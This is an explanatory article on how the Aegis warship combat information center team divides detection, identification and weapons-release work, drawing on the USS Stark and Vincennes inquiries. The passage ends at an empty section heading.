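# Division of labor in the Aegis combat information center team

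## What does the combat information center of an Aegis ship do?

The combat information center (CIC) is the room from which a warship's crew runs its sensors and weapons. On an Aegis ship, a cruiser or destroyer built around the U.S. Navy's Aegis combat system, the CIC team works with computers that can automatically find and follow aircraft, missiles and ships, and can also engage targets automatically if the commanding officer (CO), the ship's captain, permits it. The team supervises the computers and makes the judgments they cannot. Aegis first entered service in 1983 aboard the cruiser USS Ticonderoga, according to the U.S. Navy fact file *AEGIS Weapon System*. The Navy later built its Arleigh Burke class destroyers around the system.

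The Navy classifies its crews' current doctrine, so public descriptions of the combat information center are general. A much fuller public account comes from the censored version of the government's inquiry into the events of July 1988, when the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with some 290 people aboard. The equipment in that account is old, but Navy descriptions from the 2020s still describe much the same chain of work.

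### Origins in the Second World War

American warships used radar in the night battles off Guadalcanal in the second half of 1942, but at first it helped them little. *SG Radar in the Solomon Islands Campaign* (Heinz, 2025) traces the standardized combat information center (CIC) to those disappointing attempts. *Guadalcanal Proved Experimentation Works* (Hone, 2017) attributes the trouble to how ships handled the reports. Radar and other sources could have given captains a clear picture of the fighting, but every ship relied on its captain or the formation commander to assess the reports, combine them and decide what to do. In fast night actions, these officers became overwhelmed and fought by what they could see and sense for themselves.

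In November 1942 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered all ships to establish a combat information center that would receive, assimilate and evaluate information. He let the ships decide how to organize it, and they tried different arrangements and compared results. One arrangement that worked came from the destroyer USS Fletcher, where the second in command, Joseph Wylie, stood at the edge of the radar room, watched the displays, formed a picture of the battle and guided the captain and the weapons officers to their targets by voice. By late 1943, Hone writes, Wylie was running a school that taught such methods to other captains and crews.

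The United States Fleet's *Radar Bulletin No. 6 (RADSIX) CIC Manual*, issued in 1945, gave the combat information center (CIC) four main functions: to collect, display, evaluate and disseminate information. The manual describes dissemination as the hardest, because the CIC had its plots while the stations that steered the ship and aimed the guns still depended largely on voice reports. A tour of a model cruiser's CIC in the Navy magazine *CIC* (1945) covers 27 numbered posts in one semi-dark compartment. Some men plotted contacts by hand, and "talkers" passed messages to and from a telephone circuit. Radar operators changed places every 20 or 30 minutes to rest their eyes. Near the center stood an "evaluator", usually the ship's second in command, who weighed the reports and passed suggestions to the captain.

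Computers took over much of the plotting from the early 1960s. Aegis extended the automation from the plot to the weapons.

### From detection to launch

Bath (2020), in *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*, groups the parts of a ship's combat system by three functions: detect, control and engage. A finer division has seven steps: detection, tracking, identification, threat evaluation, weapon assignment, launch and assessment. Aegis does detection and tracking largely by itself. People become involved at identification and, in ordinary operation, take part in every later step.

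The SPY-1 radar detects targets. A conventional radar rotates, so its beam strikes a target once per rotation, and the ship needs a separate tracking radar for each target it plans to engage. SPY-1 has four fixed faces that together cover all directions, and a computer steers the beams, so one radar can search, track and guide missiles at the same time. The U.S. Navy fact file says it can handle more than 100 targets; *AN/SPY-1 Radar*, an undated technical summary, puts the number in the hundreds. The newest Aegis destroyers carry a more sensitive successor, SPY-6. Operators adjust the radar to the conditions, but they do not have to spot each new contact on a screen.

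Tracking turns a series of radar measurements into a track, the computer's continuing record of one detected object. Bath defines a track as all the information the combat system holds about that object: its position and velocity, its class (aircraft, cruise missile, debris), its type and, where applicable, its identity. The command-and-decision computers, the part of Aegis that holds the tactical picture, attach each new measurement to the track it belongs to, update the track and predict where the object will go next. Each track should represent one physical object, but this can fail when objects fly close together or maneuver unpredictably, or when two sensors report slightly different positions for the same object.

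Some of the data comes from other ships and aircraft over Link 16, a radio data network for sharing positions, identities and orders. It extends the team's view well past the ship's own radar horizon. But ships and aircraft designed in different decades follow different rules for numbering and identifying tracks, and the network may deliver data late or lose some of it. Computers do most of the reconciling, supervised by an operator who manages the shared picture.

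Identification is harder to automate. The ship's first tool is identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends a coded radio signal to an aircraft's transponder and reads the coded reply. Replies come in several modes. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode 3, only military aircraft use Mode 2, and Mode 5 is the encrypted military mode now in use. A proper encrypted reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply proves little. *Division Officer Training*, a Navy instruction sheet for junior officers, lists three explanations: the aircraft may be neutral, hostile, or friendly with a broken transponder. Unencrypted replies can also mislead. Admiral Fogarty, who led the Vincennes inquiry, recorded that Iranian military aircraft had used every mode then common, including the civil one, and at times flew along commercial air routes.

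Aegis can weigh such evidence using doctrine statements, which are if-then rules the crew stores for identifying or engaging tracks that meet set criteria. Bath notes that the identification rules define which further evidence the system needs before it assigns an identity. But a radar track does not show the model of aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this decision was "still a matter for human judgment".

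Threat evaluation depends even more on people, because it requires judging intent. The computers supply range, speed, altitude and heading. The team adds whatever else it can get, such as an answer to a radio challenge, an airline timetable or a warning from intelligence. Any one clue may be of little use. For example, in 1988, eighteen commercial air routes crossed the Persian Gulf and covered at least half of its navigable waters, so a crew could infer almost nothing about an aircraft's purpose from its presence in an airway.

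Once someone has decided that a track is a threat, the work becomes largely mechanical again. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025) describes how operators select a weapon and the weapon control system calculates the timing, intercept point and firing parameters. The options include missiles, guns, jamming and decoys. Most weapons need a more exact track than surveillance does, so the radar devotes more of its capacity to the chosen target. In ordinary operation, a person must order the launch and a person must carry it out; on the Vincennes, the captain himself turned the firing key. The crew can also set Aegis to fire without a new order at tracks that meet stored criteria. After launch, the ship guides the missile toward the target, and the team assesses the result and decides whether to shoot again.

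The automatic part of this chain can be very quick. *AN/SPY-1 Radar* lists a time of less than ten seconds from first detection to first missile movement among the system's strengths, but this figure was not measured in combat. On the Vincennes, seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection of the airliner and the decision to fire. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry as head of U.S. Central Command, estimated that the captain had less than one minute of that time for the decision itself. The crew spent much of the rest warning the aircraft and trying to identify it.

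### What the team sees

Crews sort tracks into identity categories. A friend is a track that the team has positively identified as friendly, and an assumed friend is one that is probably friendly. A neutral belongs to neither side, and most airliners and merchant ships are in this category. An unknown is a track that the team has evaluated but cannot yet identify. A suspect is a track whose behavior, origin or characteristics suggest an enemy, and a hostile is one that the team has concluded is an enemy.

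These labels affect what people do next, even when the evidence for them is weak. The Vincennes team first labeled the airliner "unidentified assumed hostile", an older category, before an operator announced it as an F-14 fighter. Crowe argued that the second label changed little, because a captain would have to treat a possible hostile the same way as an F-14. If he was right, a label the team assigned for lack of information mattered as much as one based on a mistaken transponder reading.

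The whole room can follow the tracks on large-screen displays. According to the Department of Defense inquiry, the Vincennes had four flat screens, each 42 inches square, which were a main source of information for the captain and his senior officers. Each track appeared as a symbol with a line for its course and speed. Operators could add a label of up to 24 characters and draw in coastlines or air lanes. The screens could not show altitude in real time, so anyone who wanted to know whether an aircraft was climbing or descending had to read the numbers on a small display at a console or ask someone who had.

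Crowe visited a mock-up of the system after the shootdown and recommended putting vital data of this kind on the large screens, so that the captain and his chief assistants would not have to shift their attention between displays. The Navy has changed the equipment since then, and the U.S. Navy fact file mentions commercially developed processors and displays on a destroyer commissioned in 2012. Someone still has to choose what a shared screen shows, because it cannot hold everything about every track.

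### Supervising an automatic system

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automatic process, monitors it and intervenes when needed. A plotter in 1945 drew each contact by hand and could hardly avoid noticing how it moved, whereas an Aegis operator receives the finished track. The operator sets the rules, checks how the computers apply them and steps in when the result looks wrong, which requires knowing both what is happening outside the ship and what the system is doing about it.

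That knowledge is usually called situational awareness, which means perceiving what is present, understanding its significance and anticipating what comes next. An operator may read correctly that an aircraft is at 12,000 feet and closing, yet fail to grasp that it is climbing along an airway. Or the operator may grasp that and still not foresee where the aircraft will be in two minutes. Each lapse makes the team's picture wrong in a different way.

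Automation can cause its own lapses. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. For example, a CIC operator might overlook a dangerous aircraft that triggered no alarm. In an error of commission, a person follows the system when it is wrong. An operator might accept a wrong identity because the computer assigned it. People can also err by trusting the system too little, and Kahn and colleagues treat Aegis as a case in which this opposite bias caused the harm.

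### Why the work needs a team

Automation removed most of the hand plotting, but the Vincennes's main air-defense watch still had seventeen posts, from the captain down, according to the inquiry's list. One person cannot watch hundreds of tracks, listen to several radio circuits and deal with more than one kind of threat at once. This was already clear at Guadalcanal, where there were far fewer contacts.

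During the seven minutes of the airliner's flight, the Vincennes was fighting at least two groups of Iranian gunboats at high speed, with one of its two main guns jammed. The ship's helicopter had come under fire. An Iranian patrol aircraft was flying about 60 miles away, where it could have passed targeting information to an attacker. The captain was also taking tactical command of other American warships. To the crew, the airliner was an unidentified aircraft approaching from an airfield that fighters used.

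Because the load is divided, each person sees part of it and hears about the rest. Crowe considered it impossible to double-check every piece of data in the heat of battle, so senior officers have to rely on their subordinates' reports. On the Vincennes, these reports traveled over a telephone net that linked the senior watchstanders. The Navy had reserved the net for a handful of coordinators, but operators at other stations had also switched into it, and the inquiry found it so busy that people had trouble getting information across. Captain William Rogers kept his own screen on the gunboats and learned about the aircraft mostly by listening to an officer who sat beside him.

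## Who does what at each console?

Public sources list from seven to seventeen members of the Aegis air-defense team, depending on whom they include. The count of seventeen is for the Vincennes. *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense* (Calfee and Rowe, 2004) describes eleven on a cruiser that coordinates air defense for a group of ships. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Program Study Initial Design* (Riffenburgh, 1991) lists seven, six of whom are also on Calfee and Rowe's list. The seventh is the commanding officer (CO).

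The commanding officer (CO) answers for the ship's weapons and decides how far to delegate their use. The tactical action officer (TAO), a watch officer, fights the ship on the CO's behalf and may release weapons within the limits the CO has authorized. Under the TAO, the air-defense coordinator, called the anti-air warfare coordinator (AAWC) in older documents, manages the ship's air picture and air engagements. Most others in the room either supply these three with information or carry out their orders.

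Public documents describe each post's duties more fully than its console's permissions, so the third column of the table lists the entries and orders that those duties require.

| Post | What the person sees | What the person may enter or order | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanding officer (CO) | Large screens, status boards and a console | Battle orders, which operators load into Aegis; permission to fire | Commanders above the ship |
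| Tactical action officer (TAO) | The same displays, plus spoken reports from the whole room | Decisions on identity and weapons, within the CO's authorization | CO |
| Air-defense coordinator | All air tracks and their identities | Identities; orders to engage air targets | TAO |
| Identification supervisor (IDS) | Transponder replies and the data on each track | Transponder interrogations and identities; radio queries and warnings when ordered | Air-defense coordinator |
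| Tactical information coordinator (TIC) | Tracks from other units beside the ship's own | Data-link settings; matches between the two sets of tracks | Air-defense coordinator and TAO |
| Missile system supervisor | Missile status and assigned targets | The firing of missiles and the close-in gun, under orders | Air-defense coordinator and TAO |
| Radar system controller | New tracks and the condition of the SPY radar | Radar search and tracking settings | Air-defense coordinator |
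| Electronic warfare supervisor | Radar signals from outside the ship and their bearings | Identifications of those signals; jamming or decoys when ordered | TAO |
| Air intercept controller | Friendly aircraft under control and the tracks around them | Courses and instructions to pilots | Air-defense coordinator |
| Combat systems coordinator | The condition of sensors, computers and weapons | Repairs and changes of set-up after a failure | TAO |
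| CIC watch officer | The room's plots, logs and displays | Evaluated reports and maneuvering advice to the bridge | Officer of the deck; the TAO on tactical matters |

The officer of the deck, in the last row, is in charge on the bridge. A cruiser that coordinates air defense for a group has extra posts, including a second TAO and a second air-defense coordinator who work for the whole force. It also has a watchstander with the call sign Red Crown, who keeps track of the group's friendly aircraft.

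Some reports bypass the usual chain. *Division Officer Training* makes the electronic warfare supervisor responsible for making sure the TAO learns immediately of any threatening signal. Because these reports do not pass through the air-defense coordinator, the TAO can notice when they disagree with the coordinator's.

The entries also differ in how many tracks they affect. An identity change by the identification supervisor affects one track. *Naval Theater Ballistic Missile Defense (TBMD)* (Brintzinghoffer, 1996) describes how operators can also write, review, change, activate and delete doctrine statements, which are stored if-then rules. A mistake in a doctrine statement can affect every track that meets its criteria, including tracks that do not exist yet.

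A parallel team watches the surface. Defense News (2019) describes a very junior operations specialist who tracks everything around the ship, a slightly less junior surface watch supervisor, and a senior surface warfare watchstander over both. They must tell the bridge about any ship that could pose a danger and recommend a course and speed to avoid it. The bridge team has to track the same ships, work out its own answers, and compare them with the surface team's. Air defense has less of this deliberate duplication because one radar and one set of computers produce most of the air picture.

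### What current Navy standards expect of enlisted sailors

Enlisted sailors do much of the console work, and the U.S. Navy publishes lists of their tasks by pay grade. These lists describe occupations and do not match tasks to watch posts, but they are much more recent than the public accounts of the posts. *Operations Specialist (OS)* (2026) covers the sailors who maintain tactical displays, track contacts and control aircraft. *Fire Controlman (Aegis) (FCA)* (2025) covers those who operate and repair the Aegis radar, computers and weapons.

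The Navy expects junior operations specialists to identify aircraft and junior fire controlmen to engage them, while more senior sailors in both occupations do both kinds of work. At pay grade E-4 (petty officer third class), an operations specialist verifies transponder information, resolves conflicting identities, matches data-link tracks with the ship's own and classifies air contacts. A fire controlman of the same grade tracks and engages air targets. The Navy lists classifying air targets as an E-6 task for fire controlmen, and managing the engagement of those targets as an E-7 (chief petty officer) task for operations specialists.

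The task lists include some checks. For example, an E-4 operations specialist configures systems to match the CO's battle orders, and an E-5 verifies the result. Recommending, assigning and validating a classification are also separate tasks, so one person could check another's work. But the U.S. Navy standard for operations specialists places all three at E-4, so the person who validates a classification may have no more experience than the person who assigned it.

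Sailors called combat air controllers direct helicopters and airplanes by radio and radar, keep them safely apart, and assist pilots in emergencies. Air intercept controllers do this work with fighters.

Older manuals divide the same labor differently. In *Division Officer Training*, a detection and tracking supervisor oversees an identification operator and the operators who track aircraft. The supervisor also runs Link 11, an older data link, and reports to the ship's weapons coordinator, who passes on firing orders. Calfee and Rowe's Aegis team has no such supervisor and assigns identification and data links to two separate posts. *Division Officer Training* also includes sailors who keep status boards and relay information by telephone. Updating status boards is still an E-4 task in 2026, as are newer tasks such as configuring automatic tracking and troubleshooting network connections.

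### How readiness conditions change the room

The number of filled posts depends on the ship's condition of readiness. At general quarters (Condition I), the whole crew goes to battle stations. In wartime steaming (Condition III), part of the crew stands watch, ready to fight at short notice, while the rest work or sleep. In peacetime steaming (Condition IV), a smaller watch handles routine sailing.

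According to *Division Officer Training*, the CIC watch officer is in charge of the CIC during peacetime steaming, and the tactical action officer (TAO) is in charge during wartime steaming and at general quarters. When a TAO is on watch, the watch officer reports to the TAO on tactics and defense and helps run the CIC. A CIC watch supervisor, usually the senior enlisted operations specialist on the team, assigns people to posts according to ability and rotates them to limit boredom and fatigue.

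Under the current standards, E-4 sailors in both occupations carry out the switch from one condition to another, and E-5 sailors supervise it. An E-6 operations specialist manages the transition of the whole room, and an E-7 coordinates it.

More people on watch means less sleep, and Calfee and Rowe tried to model the effect on errors. They interviewed five air-defense experts and used the answers to build a computer simulation of the eleven-person team. In the model, a watchstander is exhausted after sleeping less than three hours, doing heavy physical labor or spending more than six hours on demanding duty. Varying fatigue from one extreme to the other changed the error rate of the force's TAO by 67 percent, that of the electronic warfare post by 41 percent and that of the radar system controller by only 14 percent. This suggests that fatigue harms interpretation more than radar operation.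 But the figures depend on how the experts expected sailors to behave, and nobody measured them on a real watch.

Calfee and Rowe also compared two mixed teams, one with an expert but exhausted TAO leading rested beginners and the other with a rested beginner as TAO leading exhausted experts. The first team did better on everything except the time it took to detect aircraft by radar. Calfee and Rowe concluded that the state of the team matters more than the state of its commander, but either the first team's rested members or its more skilled TAO could explain the result.

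### Voice circuits

Much of what one person learns at a console reaches the others by voice. *Division Officer Training* lists six telephone circuits, which sailors still know by letter codes:

- JA, the captain's battle circuit, carries orders from command to vital stations and recommendations back.
- JC carries weapons orders between the bridge, the CIC and the weapons stations on ships without a computerized tactical data system.
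- JL carries reports from lookouts to the bridge and the CIC.
- JX carries radio and visual signals.
- 1JV carries engine, steering and line-handling orders.
- 21JS connects surface-radar operators with the people who keep the status boards.

Separate circuits keep a lookout's report from interrupting an engine order. They are less helpful to the commanding officer (CO) or tactical action officer (TAO), who needs information from several circuits at once. Aegis watchstanders also talk over headset nets, which can become overcrowded, as happened on the USS Vincennes.

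A spoken report can be late because someone else is talking or because the listener is busy with an earlier message. Calfee and Rowe model the second delay directly by giving each simulated watchstander a queue of incoming messages. The watchstander sorts them by priority, acts on them and then puts replies in an outgoing queue. The model handles fifteen kinds of reports and six kinds of orders. The experts also estimated that, once the information arrives, an aggressive decision-maker takes up to 10 seconds to reach a decision, a balanced one up to 20 and a cautious one up to 30. An aircraft at 480 knots covers four nautical miles in 30 seconds, and a report may need to pass through two or three people before anyone acts on it.

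### Who holds which part of the picture

The console operators have the raw detail. The identification supervisor knows which transponder reply came back, how often, and whether another aircraft was on nearly the same bearing. The radar system controller knows whether the track is steady. The air-defense coordinator cannot remember all of this for every aircraft, so they keep a summary, such as "unknown, civil reply, closing". The TAO and the CO use several of these summaries to judge what the aircraft is likely to do.

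Reports lose detail at each step up the chain. An identification supervisor might be fairly unsure that a reply belongs to a certain track, but if the air-defense coordinator passes it on as "civil reply", the TAO doesn't learn of the doubt. The CO and TAO, in turn, know about orders, intelligence warnings and other fights that an operator may never have heard of.

Brintzinghoffer lists three kinds of display on an Aegis ship: large screens, automated status boards that summarize readiness and tactical data, and interactive stations for commanders, TAOs and console operators. All of them draw on the same command-and-decision computers. If someone enters a wrong identity there, the CO's large screen and the coordinator's console will both show it, so a match between the two displays doesn't confirm that the identity is correct.

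Riffenburgh's report, the design for a Navy experiment, set out a way to estimate how much each member contributes to a decision. Its figures date from before any team had taken part. Experienced officers rated how much each task mattered to the team's decision, and a second set of numbers divided each task among the seven members. Estimating whether an aircraft intended to attack had a weight of .048, assessing its closing speed .034, assessing its response to IFF .031, and assessing current intelligence .019. Each of the first three tasks belonged entirely to one member, a share of 1.0. Three members divided the intelligence task in shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

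A member's contribution to a task is the task's weight multiplied by the member's share of it. The person with half the intelligence task therefore contributed .0095, about a fifth as much as the person who estimated intent. If these figures were right, only one person would estimate intent, the most important of the four tasks, and the team would have no second estimate to compare with a mistaken one.

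They are weak evidence, though, because the four tasks are examples from a much longer list and Riffenburgh called his method for dividing up the contributions unproved. He also proposed asking the members to fill in the same table after each exercise. Comparing their answers with what they had done would show where two people each believed the other was handling a task.

### One aircraft at 60 nautical miles

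Suppose an Aegis destroyer detects an unknown aircraft 60 nautical miles away, flying straight toward it at 480 knots. At eight miles a minute, the aircraft will be overhead in seven and a half minutes. The ship plans to question it by radio at 30 miles and warn it at 20. Those two distances are sample settings from Calfee and Rowe's simulation, not Navy doctrine. The events below are invented, but the division of work follows the duties in the table.

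When the SPY radar starts a track, the radar system controller checks that it is steady and reports a new air contact to the air-defense coordinator. The tactical information coordinator finds a similar track from another ship, two miles from the destroyer's own and with a different number, and has to decide whether both tracks are the same aircraft. Keeping two tracks for one aircraft makes the team worry about a second aircraft that does not exist, while merging the tracks of two aircraft removes a real one from the display. The radar system controller can catch either mistake by checking how many objects the ship's own radar is following.

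Meanwhile, the identification supervisor interrogates the aircraft's transponder and gets a civil reply but no encrypted military one. The electronic warfare supervisor detects a signal on the same bearing from a type of radar that airliners carry, and reports it to the TAO. Neither clue proves much alone, but they are more useful together because they come from different equipment. If the signal had come from a fighter's radar, the TAO would have had reason to question whether the civil reply came from this aircraft.

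After a minute the aircraft is at 52 miles. The air-defense coordinator considers the two reports along with the aircraft's course, speed, altitude and point of origin. The evidence is still thin, so the coordinator keeps the aircraft classified as unknown and recommends querying it at 30 miles. How suspicious the team should be depends partly on what it expected. Calfee and Rowe's simulation adds weighted evidence into a score and compares it with thresholds that change with the general threat level. An aircraft that scores 460 counts as neutral at threat level white, suspect at yellow and hostile at red.

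The TAO informs the CO and asks for the aircraft's altitude. The identification supervisor reads out 24,000 feet, then 24,000 again a few seconds later. The TAO learns more from two numbers than from the word "level" because anyone on the net can compare them and notice if a later report does not fit. The TAO also asks the air intercept controller whether the unknown could be one of the friendly aircraft under control. It could not be, and the nearest fighter needs six minutes to get close enough to see it.

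The TAO orders the query when the aircraft is 30 miles away, three minutes and 45 seconds after detection. The identification supervisor calls the aircraft by its position, course and altitude and asks the pilot to identify it, but nobody answers. With less than four minutes left, the destroyer is already late by the standard of one of Riffenburgh's test scenarios. In that scenario, an aircraft comes out from behind Iran's mountains and descends toward an escorted ship, and the last moment to react is when it is 32 miles away at 400 knots, which leaves almost five minutes.

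The missile system supervisor reports that missiles are ready and waits for an order. At 20 miles, the identification supervisor broadcasts a warning to turn away and again gets no reply. With two and a half minutes left, the air-defense coordinator recommends treating the aircraft as suspect. The TAO takes that recommendation to the CO, who has to decide how to interpret the lack of reply.

The combat systems coordinator then reports a fault in the transmitter that the identification supervisor has been using, so the pilot may not have heard either call. The identification supervisor repeats the warning on another radio, and the pilot answers with an airline flight number and turns. The air-defense coordinator approves changing the aircraft's identity to neutral, and the identification supervisor enters the change. The tactical information coordinator checks that the new identity has gone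 out over the data link, since other ships may still list the aircraft as unknown.

The combat systems coordinator could correct the team because the fault report did not depend on anything the others had said. Repeating someone else's report would not have corrected an error. If the identification supervisor had misread the altitude and reported that the aircraft was descending, the air-defense coordinator might have passed this on to the TAO, who had already heard it on the net. The TAO would then have had two reports of a descent, both from one misreading. Someone would have had to look at the altitude again to catch the error.

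## Who on the ship may order a weapon fired?

The commanding officer (CO) has the authority to fire the ship's weapons and delegates part of it to the tactical action officer (TAO) on watch, because the CO cannot always be in the combat information center (CIC) and an attack may leave no time to call them there.

The CO cannot delegate responsibility for the result. Article 0802 of Navy Regulations, in the U.S. Navy's *The Commanding Officer*, states that "the responsibility of the commanding officer for his or her command is absolute", with narrow exceptions such as relief by a competent authority. The same rule, which also appears in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets the CO delegate authority for carrying out details, but this "shall in no way relieve the commanding officer of his or her continued responsibility".

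The TAO is accountable too. In *This is the TAO…*, Okerman (2019) quotes a commander on the aircraft carrier USS John C. Stennis as saying that the TAO and the officer of the deck both have to answer for it when the ship gets into trouble. Delegating authority therefore makes the TAO accountable without making the person who delegated it any less so.

### What the captain delegates

Captains delegate through written orders. On the frigate USS Stark in 1987, the captain had designated a lieutenant in writing as a qualified TAO. The executive officer, the ship's second in command, had written authority to direct the TAO in an emergency and relieve him if necessary.

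Bailey, Evans and Timmerman (2025) describe how such orders fit together in Carrier Strike Group Eight. They write about an information warfare TAO, who acts for one of the group's commanders rather than directing a single ship in combat, but the method is similar. Standing orders list the officer's duties, what they must report and when they may depart from guidance. Daily messages and night orders adapt these orders to the current situation. Pre-planned responses authorize sets of actions in advance, for emergencies when waiting for permission would take too long.

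The exact limits on an Aegis TAO's authority are not public because captains do not publish their battle orders. In general, the TAO may defend the ship when the captain is absent or time is short. For example, a captain's night orders might let the TAO question and warn an aircraft, turn the ship and prepare decoys without asking anyone. The TAO would have to call the captain about any unknown aircraft within 50 miles, and would need permission to fire unless an attack was so close that calling first would leave no time to defend the ship. The captain would keep the decisions that can wait, such as whether to attack an enemy that is not threatening the ship or whether to let Aegis fire automatically.

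Under orders like these, the TAO must decide whether the aircraft is a threat and whether there is still time to call the captain. A TAO who mistakes a threat for a harmless aircraft may never consider whether there is time to call, because there seems to be no need.

The captain also has to be easy to reach and informed enough to give a useful answer. Carrier Strike Group Eight had to build new displays and find ways for its information warfare commander to listen to radio circuits in places that had not had them.

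### Rules that bind both officers

Rules of engagement set out when a force may use its weapons, and they bind both the CO and the TAO. A ship may respond to a hostile act, which is an attack or other use of force against the ship or someone it is protecting. It may also respond to hostile intent, which is the threat of imminent force, so it does not have to wait for the enemy to shoot first.

Hostile intent is much harder to judge, because the team has to infer it from behavior. When an aircraft's radar stops searching and locks on to the ship, the pilot may be about to launch a missile, but may also be trying to identify the ship or intimidate its crew.

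Self-defense is a duty as well as a right, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires a CO to take "all necessary and appropriate action in self-defense of the command". The Navy classifies most current rules for particular regions, but parts of the rules in force in the Persian Gulf in 1987 are public. They come from Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's formal investigation of the attack on the Stark, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with his opinions removed.

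Under the 1987 rules, a ship first asked a potentially hostile aircraft for its identity and intentions. If the aircraft kept coming without a satisfactory answer, the ship warned it that it was in danger and might face defensive measures. If the pilot ignored the radio, the crew had to attract his attention another way. Force had to be necessary and proportional. The rules also included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

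Weapons control orders add a separate limit based on how sure the team is of a target's identity. Commanders can change them as the situation changes:

- Under "weapons free", a ship may fire at any target it has not positively identified as friendly.
- Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile.
- Under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defense or on a specific order.

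If an unknown aircraft has ignored two radio calls, the TAO still cannot engage it under weapons tight just because it is unknown. Weapons free would remove that restriction, but the rules of engagement would still apply, and the aircraft could be an airliner with a broken radio. Even under weapons hold, the TAO may defend the ship.

### How an officer becomes a TAO

The Navy created the post of tactical action officer (TAO) in the 1970s, when anti-ship missiles had made it dangerous to wait for the captain. The first missile that hit the Stark took about two minutes to cover some 22 nautical miles, too little time to wake a captain, bring them to the CIC and explain the situation.

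Candidates learn partly at school and partly on watch. *Designing and Implementing Intelligent Tutoring Instruction for Tactical Action Officers* (Stottler, Davis and colleagues, 2007) describes three months of classroom and simulator training at the Surface Warfare Officers School in Newport, Rhode Island. The school has also used a scoring tool, described in CRESST's *Assessment of Navy Tactics*, that lets an evaluator and a commanding officer rate a student's responses to simulated air, surface and undersea threats.

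By April 2021, the Navy had added a nine-week course for Aegis TAOs at Dahlgren, Virginia. Captain Russ Sanchez, head of the Aegis training center, told the Naval Education and Training Command that missile defense classes had traditionally been 80 percent technical and 20 percent tactical, while most students needed the tactics. Students on the new course spend at least 80 percent of their time in a simulated CIC. They concentrate on the posts of TAO, air-defense coordinator, surface warfare coordinator and ballistic missile defense officer.

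In the first scenarios, students follow a single threat from detection to engagement. Students also practice assigning identities to aircraft and ships. Later scenarios add strike groups, friendly fighters and ballistic missiles, and the last ones put students in unfavorable weather, geography and tactical positions. Instructors grade each student as basic, intermediate, advanced or master. Sanchez called the graduates "confident and competent", but he did not compare their decisions with those of officers trained the old way.

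Officers need more than a course to qualify. On the Stennis, which is not an Aegis ship, officers took a six-week course and qualified first as a watch officer, then as an air-defense coordinator. Okerman reports that going from watch officer to TAO usually took six to 12 months. TAOs must also stay in practice after they qualify. *Navy Issues New Requirements Watchstanders* reports that the commander of the Naval Surface Force has set minimum proficiency requirements for them and several other watchstanders.

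More recently, Carrier Strike Group Eight has put its information warfare TAOs through their own demanding qualification process. Candidates stand two watches under instruction at each post they will supervise and five more as TAO, then go before an oral board. Bailey and his coauthors, who include the group's commander, report that these officers gave useful advice in combat in the Red Sea.

### The attack on USS Stark

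On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at USS Stark in the central Persian Gulf, killing 37 of its crew. The Stark was a frigate without Aegis, so the attack did not test Aegis equipment. But the ship had a captain, a tactical action officer (TAO) and written delegation of authority much like those on an Aegis ship, and the attack is the best-documented case of a TAO who acted too late.

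Iraq was at war with Iran and regularly attacked shipping in the Gulf. Before the Stark arrived, Navy briefers told its officers that a deliberate attack on an American ship was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. The day before the Stark was attacked, its captain, Glenn Brindel, attended another briefing on recent Iraqi flights against ships.

An American radar aircraft began reporting the Mirage about an hour before the attack. Brindel stopped in the CIC at about 8:15 p.m. and told the TAO, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, to keep a close eye on it. He then went to the bridge for a high-speed engine trial. At 8:55 he asked why the ship's own radar was not showing the Mirage, and an operator changed the radar's range setting. Brindel left for his cabin a few minutes later, and nobody told him that the CIC had found the aircraft.

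By about 9:01 an operator was tracking the Mirage continuously. A minute later he told Moncrief that it would pass within four nautical miles of the Stark. At about the same time, the Mirage's radar locked on to the ship for several seconds, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's 1988 analysis, *Stark Report*. At 9:03, with the Mirage 43 miles away, the operator asked permission to send the standard radio warning. Moncrief replied, "No, wait." An Exocet had a nominal range of 38 miles, so a call then would have reached the pilot shortly before he could fire.

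Moncrief and others on the watch expected the Mirage to fly past and had begun to collect data for a report they would have to file afterward. At 9:05 it turned toward the ship, 32.5 miles away, and nobody in the CIC noticed. Moncrief saw the turn about two minutes later, roughly when the pilot launched the first missile.

Moncrief now tried to do several things at once. He had an ensign call the captain, Brindel, but nobody answered in the cabin and he was not on the bridge. Moncrief ordered radio warnings, and an operator sent two, neither in the required wording. He sent the ensign, who was also the CIC watch officer, to the weapons control console, which nobody was operating. The executive officer was sitting there and had to get up. The executive officer had come in on routine business at 9:04 and had not asked what was going on.

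The technician who ran the ship's close-in gun and one of its fire-control radars had gone to the toilet without telling Moncrief. Another sailor ran outside to arm the launchers for chaff, the metallic strips that decoy a missile's radar. At 9:09 a lookout reported an incoming missile, but Moncrief did not get the report. The first missile hit within the minute, and the second followed 20 to 30 seconds later. The Stark never fired a weapon or launched a decoy.

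The U.S. Navy investigation also recorded that Brindel believed the ship was in Condition III Yellow, while Moncrief and the ensign believed it was in Condition III White, a lower state of alert. Brindel had therefore delegated the watch to officers who were less ready to fight than he thought.

Some later accounts get basic facts wrong. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) gives the number of dead as 27, but the investigation lists 37, including 36 sailors whose remains the Navy recovered and one who was missing and presumed dead. The paper also states that the commander decided not to engage the aircraft, but Brindel did not know that his ship had found it. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that the Navy reprimanded Brindel and Moncrief, and both left the service.

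### A shot too late or too soon

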